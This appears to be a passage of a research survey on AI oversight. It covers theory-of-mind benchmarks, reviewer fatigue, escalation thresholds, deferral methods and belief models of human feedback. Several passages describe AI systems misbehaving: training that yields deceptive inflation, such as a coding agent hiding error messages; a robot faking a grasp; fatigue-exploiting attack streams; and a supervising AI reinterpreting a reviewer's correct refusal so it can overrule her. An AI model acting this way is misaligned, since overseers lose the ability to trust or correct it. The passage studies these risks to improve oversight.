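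| People | 82.5% or 93.0% | 93.5% |

The GPT-5.4 rows come from Liao and colleagues. The rows above them, and the lower figure for people on MMToM-QA, come from Yi and colleagues. The unaided scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o scored lower on MMToM-QA (44.0%) than on MuMA-ToM (63.6%) when Liao and colleagues tested it, but higher on MMToM-QA when Yi and colleagues did.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly because they misread events and lose track of them, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs. The size of the gains supports this. But the program also records who has seen and heard what, which is a large part of knowing what someone believes. The experiment therefore shows that models are bad at keeping track of facts, including facts about people, but it doesn't cleanly separate facts about the world from facts about minds.

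In most of the remaining errors, the model draws the wrong conclusion from a correct record. This was true of 27 of the 40 errors that Yi and colleagues read. In the other 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of the 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the model concludes that she was looking for chips.

A company's logs could supply much of the bookkeeping. Mistakes like the one about Karen would be harder to fix, because they concern what a person wants. The supervising AI has to get that right when it decides whether an approval was careless or malicious.

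### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average.

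In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 scores 98.5% on questions about what a person knows, 64.4% on predicting what she will do and 40.0% on judging whether her action was reasonable. Of the 21 models, o1-preview was best at predicting behaviour, with 84.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 was best at judging it, with 65.8%. GPT-4o makes the same kind of error about a snake hidden in a closed toolbox. It predicts that a neighbour who sees only the toolbox will call animal control, even when prompted to think step by step.

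A score below 50% on the judgement questions means a model tends to blame people for ignoring facts they didn't have. Part of the effect may come from the word "reasonable", which a model could take to mean that the action turned out well. Even so, the error would matter at the company, where a supervising AI that audits approvals after a failed deployment could mark the reviewer down for missing a change nobody had shown her. A track-record model built on such audits would underrate her from then on.

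Models do much better when reminded of their own answer about what the person knows. With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement, though GPT-4o still reached only 42.2% on judgement. The company could build such a reminder into the supervising AI by having it first write down what the reviewer knew, then predict or assess what she does.

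*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines how far reminders, extra training and worked examples can close the gap between recognising what people know and predicting what they will do. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7%. Worked examples also improved its predictions, but they lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

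The models still did poorly on stories in which people's mental states change over time. The best of the three scored 42.2%, even with a table of the correct mental states in the prompt. All three were small, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in frontier models. Scores on this test also depend on the method, since Gu and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 88.1% on knowledge and 38.5% on behaviour.

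*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their understanding of a partner. It put AI agents in a simulated house, gave each one private information and limited their messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their partners knew. However, the researchers had generated the tasks, especially the hard ones, largely from examples that current models failed. On the standard tasks, some models scored at least as high on completing tasks as on answering questions. Gemini Pro completed 39% of its attempts and correctly answered 28% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

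### Whether tests for children work on language models

A language model has probably read about the Sally and Anne test many times, unlike a child who passes it. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on slightly changed versions of the familiar stories. In one of the original stories, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed it contained chocolate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

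Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, collect several replies. One group wrote a new set of tests, and GPT-4 still did much better than chance, though about 10 percentage points worse than people. Another group found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories came from missing knowledge about objects. Models made far fewer mistakes when the story stated that people can see through a transparent bag. This is a good defence of the claim that models can represent beliefs, but it doesn't help a company much, because a supervising AI that fails to account for a collapsed panel hiding half the code change from a reviewer will still misjudge what she believed.

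*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a game instead of the children's stories. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one version, only the first player knows the other's profession. The first player should choose the word that fits the second player's profession, because the second player can't guess the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time, while most of the 14 models did it in 20 to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared. A supervising AI that made this mistake would omit information from its briefing because it wrongly assumed the reviewer already knew it.

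A story also gives the model facts about people that it would lack in a real conversation. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, therefore warn that good results on stories may not carry over to conversations. They also found that newer open models had improved more in reading comprehension than in theory of mind. *Position* (2024) calls existing theory-of-mind benchmarks broken because they measure what a model says about others rather than how well it adapts to them. Its evidence comes from very simple games with very simple partners, so it shows that a model can do well on one and poorly on the other, but not how often this would happen in an office.

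### Predicting groups and predicting individuals

The catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers could help a company estimate how many dangerous commands a similar group would catch, but it is very little help in predicting whether a particular reviewer will catch the next one. Two well-known projects show how different predicting a group is from predicting an individual.

Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on data from psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, preprint 2024, published in *Nature* 2025). The data cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. Centaur reads a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. Its predictions were better than those of specialised psychological models, as Pirolli acknowledges in *Not Even Wrong* (2025).

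Pirolli objects to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same answers. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about someone else taking part in an experiment continues, rather than taking part itself. These are strong objections to Centaur as a model of the mind, but they matter less for a supervising AI, which could use accurate predictions without a correct theory of the reviewer's mind.

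*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports tests of Centaur including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and it predicted people's choices less well than a model built for the task. When Centaur made its own choices, it kept following outdated rules far more often than people do. Even on tasks from its training, it predicted the next choice well from a real person's history but failed to reproduce typical human patterns when it generated whole sessions. Reviewing an agent's commands is probably further from Centaur's training than sorting cards is.

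Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used each transcript to answer surveys as that person. Its answers matched the participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The paper's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 71% on the same measure.

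The simulations were much better at predicting groups than individuals. Across five experiments, effect sizes among simulated people correlated at 0.98 with those among real people. For individual behaviour in economic games, the correlation was 0.66, even after the same kind of adjustment for people's inconsistency.

A later study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for caution about simulating individuals. It compared people with their simulations in 19 new experiments. The simulations were about 75% accurate, no better than simulations based on demographics alone. Their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, though detailed personal information did improve the correlation.

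Surveys mostly cover stable opinions, while a reviewer's decision also depends on the command she is reviewing and how tired she is. Her record on planted errors is likely to be a better guide than an interview-based simulation to whether she will catch a bad command, and it is much less intrusive.

### What models infer about their users

Models can also infer personal facts from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had them guess eight attributes, including location, income, age and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. For example, someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane at some intersections. Human annotators had supplied the correct answers by reading the users' profiles, so the study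 covers attributes that a careful person could also infer, though GPT-4 was much faster and cheaper. The study provides less evidence about how well models infer behavioural traits, such as whether a reviewer gives way to senior colleagues.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences inside the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's internal activity during a conversation. Altering these internal representations changed the model's answers, so the model was using them. A supervising AI may therefore represent some of these attributes of the reviewer as it reads her messages, even if the company never asked it to profile her. But the four attributes are broad, and finding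 them doesn't show that a model represents what she believes about a particular command.

### What the supervising AI needs and what researchers have measured

None of these tests used real reviewers at work. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it measured how often people missed dangerous commands, not whether an AI could predict who would miss them.

| Capability needed | Best evidence | Main gap |
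|---|---|---|
| Tracking who has seen what | GPT-5.4 reaches 98.0% on belief questions in MMToM-QA | Simulated households with complete records; logs don't show what a reviewer took in |
| Separating error from intent | GPT-5.4 reaches 84.7% on MuMA-ToM's questions about social goals | Guesses at the level of chance about goals in MMToM-QA; no test includes tired or careless reviewers |
| Predicting action from belief | With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 96.9% on behaviour in SimpleToM | GPT-5 reaches 64.4% without one; no results for newer frontier models |
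| Modelling beliefs about the AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always coordinates with a partner who doesn't know its role | The partner is a copy of the same model; no test covers a reviewer's trust in her supervisor |
| Knowing when the estimate is poor | No direct evidence | Tests score whether answers are right, not whether the model's confidence is justified |
| Predicting one particular person | Simulations from interviews match 69% of survey answers, against 81% for the people themselves | Opinions in surveys, not decisions at work; weak correlations in later experiments |

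## Choosing when to ask a reviewer with limited attention

Escalating an action helps only if the reviewer is likely to judge it better than the supervising AI would. Her chance of doing so falls as requests pile up and depends on what the AI tells her about each one.

### Why reviewers get worse at reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues use decades of automation research to explain why people who approve agents' actions tend to get worse at it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Sending the reviewer fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it may do little about automation bias. She could read a command carefully and still approve it because the agent's summary sounds confident.

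Loss of skill is slower. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases the system can't handle. She called this an irony of automation. Suppose the company's reviewer used to write database changes herself, and agents now write all of them. After a year she is out of practice, and she sees only the changes that the supervising AI can't judge. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

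Some people expect these effects to fade as users adapt, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That difference is a good reason to expect more work for reviewers, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to do it. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but it didn't test loss of skill, which would take months to appear.

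Careless approvals may also affect the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users object. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well, and the company counts the approval as a success. Training on many such approvals favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. The reviewer can then approve the next plan more easily without thinking, so her approvals become an even worse guide to whether the plans are good. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop and don't measure it, but each step is plausible, and the robot claw that only appeared to hold a ball shows that training on approval can go wrong in this way.

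They propose several signals that oversight is failing:

- **Review time.** The reviewer answers faster while approving just as often, or takes no longer over complicated actions than over simple ones.
- **Override rate.** She disagrees with the agents less and less.
- **Requests for evidence.** She doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

A supervising AI could collect all of these signals for a state model, but each has an innocent explanation. She may be faster because she has learned the codebase, and she may object less because the agents have improved. To tell the difference, the company would have to check a sample of her approvals independently. The signals also become less useful once people know about them, since anyone can leave a request open for thirty seconds before approving it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them is a form of workplace surveillance.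 They suggest detecting the feedback loop itself by checking whether agents' summaries become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue.

### Setting a threshold for escalation

The simulated guard in Turan's paper shows how a state model could change what a supervising AI escalates. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others. Turan judges thresholds by the following costs.

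| Correct label | Cost of letting it run | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These penalties favour escalating on slight suspicion. If an action should be blocked with probability p and is otherwise safe, letting it run carries an average penalty of 50p, while escalating it carries a penalty of 1. Escalating is therefore better whenever p is above 2%. On Turan's test set of 125 actions, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

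That calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action she sees. If she catches each one with probability r, the expected loss from escalating is 1 + 50p(1 − r), and the break-even point rises to p = 0.02/r. This is 4% for a reviewer who catches half of the dangerous actions and 10% for one who catches a fifth. Turan's guard can only allow or escalate, but the company's supervising AI could also block the action or hold it until another engineer is free, so the company need not let a 9% risk through when its reviewer is tired.

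Turan models the reviewer's reliability as a function of her load, the number of requests she has reviewed:

r(load) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, she catches everything for the first 25 requests, and then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request. It is 0.5 at a load of 50 and stays at 0.2 from a load of 65 onwards.

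Turan then varied the threshold and recorded how many dangerous actions ran, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action does worse than the best policy because it uses up the reviewer's attention on actions that probably don't need it. With C = 25, the best policy sends her 80 of the 125 actions, and she reviews about 15 of them at her lowest reliability. If the guard sends her all 125, she reviews about 60 at her lowest reliability. The 45 extra actions are the ones the guard considers least risky, but they push dangerous actions later in the queue, when she catches only one in five. Escalating too few actions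 also does worse, because the guard then lets more dangerous actions through.

This is a simulation by one independent author, and the result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Turan also chose and labelled the 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. Two-thirds should have required approval or been blocked, which is probably far more than in ordinary work, so 64% would be a poor choice for a company's own escalation rate. The labels are also debatable. When a language model labelled the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45.

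The assumed reviewer is also much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, even when the testers were fresh. With Turan's costs, the testers' catch rate of about 17% early in a session would put the break-even point at about 12%, and their later rate of about 5% would put it at about 40%. If real reviewers resemble the testers, a company would gain more by helping them read the first request properly than by finding the ideal number of requests.

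An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, a malicious action arrives after a stream of harmless ones. Against a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. Against a guard that escalates 26%, the attack fails until the stream reaches about 100 actions. With a long enough stream, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either guard. A sudden rise in harmless escalations from one agent could therefore be a warning sign.

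### Deferring to people who get tired

Turan doesn't claim to have invented any of this. It builds on a field called learning to defer, in which developers train a system both to make decisions and to recognise which ones to hand to a person. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the system should hand over a case when:

P(person is right about this case, now) ≥ P(AI is right about this case)

Most methods treat the person's accuracy as constant over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a method that counts how many cases the person has already handled. In its model, accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls with fatigue. FALCON learns by trial and error over whole sessions of 100 or 200 cases, within limits on how many the person may receive. It can therefore learn to leave a moderately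 hard case to the AI so that the person is fresher for a harder one, which a fixed threshold like Turan's can't do.

FALCON beat methods that assume people's accuracy stays constant on four sets of images, including when the simulated people tired in ways that weren't in its training. But the simulated people made mistakes at random, regardless of how hard the image was, and never recovered from fatigue during a session. A company couldn't use this model of fatigue to decide when a reviewer should take a break, because breaks have no effect in it.

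With several reviewers, the supervising AI also has to choose among them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case. It then assigns the whole batch to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. At the company, this might mean sending package installations to a second engineer so that the one who knows databases has time for database changes. DeCCaF can learn from past cases that only one person answered, which suits a company where two people rarely review the same action. It limits each person's workload but, as Turan points out, it doesn't model their accuracy falling as they work.

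### Data from real reviewers

Attention checks can miss a substantial decline in accuracy. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined the records of people who had labelled small photographs and found nine who passed the official attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

Mou and colleagues used the accuracy curves of three annotators to train a system that allowed for how each one's accuracy drifted over time. They then replayed each annotator's 200 real answers. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. All three annotators were known to drift, so a company with steadier reviewers should expect smaller gains.

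Most of the benefit came from knowing each person's usual fatigue curve. In simulated tests, hiding the annotator's recent results from the system reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when someone did unusually badly, adding as much as 0.58 points when accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. If this holds for code review, the supervising AI might need little more than a count of today's requests and a typical fatigue curve. That would be less intrusive than scoring every answer, although someone has to score answers for a while to learn the curve.

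Fatigue curves from other professions may not apply to reviewers of coding agents. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so later readings produced more false alarms. Reviewers of coding agents seem to make the opposite mistake of approving too much. A supervising AI that used the radiologists' curve would predict that a tired reviewer would refuse safe commands, and might rely too much on her approvals.

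### When people and AI make different mistakes

Even a fresh reviewer adds nothing if she makes the same mistakes as the AI. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the potential for this. They had 416 paid raters judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, including unsafe plans by agents and conversations in which an AI might be lying. The results below compare the most common answer among three unaided raters with the answer of a Claude Sonnet model.

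| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. A system that chose the correct answer whenever either gave it would have reached 78.0%. Adding a second AI model would help less, because Sonnet and Google's Gemini shared more errors with each other than with people.

How much a reviewer can improve on the AI's answers depends on the task and on how good the AI is. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a test in which GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. On 8.9% of items, people were right and the model was wrong. In one set of tasks about sabotage by agents, people's strength was noticing patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations.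 The raters in both studies were members of the public, so experienced engineers might do considerably better on code.

### Predicting when people will be right

To benefit from the 12.7% of cases where only people were right, a supervising AI needs a signal that picks out cases where a person is more likely to be right than it is. It can't hand over cases at random, because there were more cases where only the AI was right (15.5%).

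Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that an AI fact-checker's confidence can indicate when to ask people instead. Their AI searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

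The two later studies covered a wider range of tasks and had much less success. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, in a study too small to distinguish this from no gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

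The difference probably lies in how well the AI's confidence tracks its mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell less. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is informative, but not enough to show when a person would do better. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance. In Shi and colleagues' tests, choosing by the content of the question found more of the cases where people were right, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

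This suggests that the company's supervising AI may reasonably use its own confidence to decide when to ask the reviewer about ordinary doubts, such as whether a package is the right version. Confidence is a poor guide when an agent hides what it is doing, because the supervising AI may be confident that the action is harmless and never ask.

### How help can remove the reviewer's corrections

The supervising AI could try to improve the reviewer's judgment by sharing its analysis with her. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

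| | Unaided | With suggested answers | Unaided | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model compared | Sonnet | Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On unsafe plans by agents, the task closest to the company's, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. Raters still missed mistakes when they were offered alternatives. In a test about AI lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences.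 On some factual tasks, the assistants also lacked the web search that the AI used when it answered alone.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but did not clearly improve where it was wrong. Splitting tasks into smaller questions failed on deception for a different reason. The AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and never asked whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A supervising AI could make the same mistake by asking the reviewer whether each command is valid, but not why the agent is trying to run it.

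Some kinds of help avoid this problem. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. When raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident answers gave 91.3% accuracy overall. This is a reason for the company to show the reviewer the server name and the number of customer records before any recommendation, or without one.

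The evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the cases the AI was unsure about. The supervising AI would therefore have to keep testing whether its help still works, as well as whether the reviewer is still reliable.

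These results also suggest that a track-record model should show how often the reviewer is right when the AI is wrong. With the smaller questions, people's overall accuracy rose by two points while their corrections of the AI fell by two-fifths. If the company records only overall accuracy, it will count this as an improvement. It might even come to prefer an engineer who always agrees with the supervising AI, since she would be exactly as accurate as the AI, even though she would never correct it.

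To build that record, the company has to find cases where the AI is wrong, including some where it was confident. It could send the reviewer a small random share of the actions the supervising AI would otherwise allow, and have a second engineer settle disagreements. Mou and colleagues also suggest occasional handovers, so that the system can detect when someone's accuracy recovers. But most of the sampled actions would be harmless, and reviewing each one would take some of the attention the reviewer needs for the rest of her queue.

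## Interpreting human feedback, and when to overrule it

Once the reviewer has answered, the supervising AI has to decide what to learn from her answer and whether to follow it. Suppose she approved a deletion because she thought the database was a test copy. Her approval is good evidence that she doesn't mind deleting test copies, but poor evidence that she wants to delete this database. The AI will learn the wrong lesson if it takes her approval at face value, but letting it reinterpret her answers also lets it find reasons to ignore her when she is right.

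### Crediting feedback to what the person believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to learn from people who misunderstand what an AI system did. The system should credit their feedback to what they believed had happened, even if something else happened. They describe behaviour in terms of features, the high-level properties that a person cares about, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. Each feature has three numbers:

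- **λ (lambda)** is how strongly the feature is really present.
- **ε (epsilon)** is how strongly the person believes it is present, given what she saw.
- **R** is how much she values it.

The true value of the behaviour, which they call its return, and the person's feedback are then two sums over the features:

true return = ⟨λ, R⟩ = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

feedback = ⟨ε, R⟩ = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

R is the same in both, because the person applies her real values to her beliefs about what happened, which may be wrong. If the system knows ε, it can use her feedback to work out R and then apply it to what really happened.

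The behaviour of the robot that learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball can be described with two features, "the hand grasped the ball" and "the hand was only in front of the ball". For illustration, we assume the rater values the first at 1 and the second at 0. In the video, the hand is only in front of the ball, so λ = (0, 1), but the rater thinks she sees a grasp, so ε = (1, 0). So she gives feedback of 1 for behaviour with a true return of 0.

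| | Equation for the rater's values | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Without the belief model | 0 × R(grasp) + 1 × R(in front) = 1 | Holding the hand in front is worth 1 |
| With the belief model | 1 × R(grasp) + 0 × R(in front) = 1 | Grasping is worth 1 |

The belief model would change what training rewards from repeating the trick to grasping the ball. But any value for holding the hand in front fits the second equation. To determine that value, the system needs more evidence, such as a second video filmed from the side, in which the rater can see that the hand is empty and gives 0.

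That second video wouldn't be enough to correct a system without the belief model. Such a system would treat the ratings as two scores for the same behaviour, 1 the first time and 0 the second. A least-squares fit would average them and value the trick at 0.5.

The idea grew out of earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training language models on people's ratings. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to this method when raters see only part of what an AI system does. They proved that under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. A coding agent might hide error messages so that a failed run looks clean. In overjustification, the system puts extra effort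 into making a good impression. The agent might spend an hour producing reassuring logs that the reviewer would rather do without.

Lang and colleagues also showed that accounting for the rater's limited view can help. In some cases, her feedback then determines the true returns, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. In other realistic cases, several possibilities for the true returns remain however much feedback she gives. Lang and colleagues represented the rater's belief as a probability distribution over every sequence of steps the AI might have taken. Lang and Forré used features instead, because people don't think in such distributions and nobody could write one down for a complex task.

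### What feedback leaves open

Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the differences between possible return functions that a person's feedback can't settle. They illustrate it with a coding agent whose code is judged on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A reviewer rates several pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. If she notices none in the others either, her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A system could fit her feedback perfectly and still reward agents for insecure code.

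One more piece of code is enough to fix this, provided she notices a vulnerability in it. Suppose she values valid code at +1 and a vulnerability at −5, and neither piece has any of the other features. She gives +1 to the first piece, whose vulnerability she missed, and −4 to the second, whose vulnerability she found. From the difference, the system can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her and mark the first piece down to −4, even though she approved it.

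Theorem 2.11 in their paper gives the general condition. The ambiguity vanishes if, for every possible behaviour, there are weights Z such that:

λ(behaviour) = Z₁ε(observation 1) + Z₂ε(observation 2) + …

This means that the true features of anything the agent might do must be a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed were present when she gave feedback. Applying the same weights to her feedback then gives the true return. In the example, the code she misjudged has the features she believed the other piece had, so the other piece gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

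She doesn't have to notice every flaw, as long as she sometimes notices each kind. The company could arrange this by including some obvious vulnerabilities in the code she rates. Prior knowledge of her values can also make up for missing feedback. If the developers already know that two features matter to her equally, they need feedback on only one.

Nobody can list every feature a real reviewer uses or measure what she believes about each, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce both her feedback and the true returns, whatever her values are. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit her feedback under the substitute will give the correct returns. The substitute leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more.

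In their example, a robot hand can press a button in a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid from only one side and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A substitute model may treat mirror-image scenes as different, as long as it assumes that she values them equally. Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns, because the system could reward a press in one scene and penalise it equally in the mirror image, and the two would cancel out in everything she sees.

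In practice, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a large pretrained model. Its internal activity while it reads the full record of a task would stand in for λ. A second version, limited to the rater's understanding, would stand in for ε. They propose making this version by giving the model only what the rater saw, prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable copy from its training. The system would learn a linear function that uses the second version to predict the rater's feedback, then apply that function to the first.

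They call the second version the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate someone's answers without its internal activity matching what that person understood. The work is entirely theoretical and seems to have no published tests yet. The theory assumes that people can give exact scores and that the values of features simply add up, and it offers no guarantee if the belief model is only approximately right.

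The method also depends on an accurate λ. A supervising AI that knows about the vulnerability could tell the reviewer about it and ask again, which would usually be better than reinterpreting her approval. Belief models are more useful for learning from thousands of old approvals that nobody will redo.

### How a belief model can explain away a correct refusal

The same equations can lead a system to ignore good feedback. Suppose the reviewer finds a real vulnerability and scores the code −4. The supervising AI has missed the vulnerability, so its own estimate of λ contains only "valid". It can still explain her score by assuming that she wrongly believes there is a vulnerability. With that belief in the equation, her score again implies that she values valid code at +1 and a vulnerability at −5.

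Those values are correct, including how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. But the supervising AI applies them to its own beliefs about the code and concludes that the code is worth +1, so it overrules her when she finds a vulnerability.

Her score fits this explanation perfectly, so looking at the score again won't reveal the mistake. More generally, behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her errors. The system needs other evidence about who is wrong, such as a second engineer's reading of the code. Without it, the system has to weigh its own chance of being wrong against hers.

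### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an AI system would have reason to let a person stop it. They describe a robot that aims only to do what is best for a person, but isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
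3. It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.

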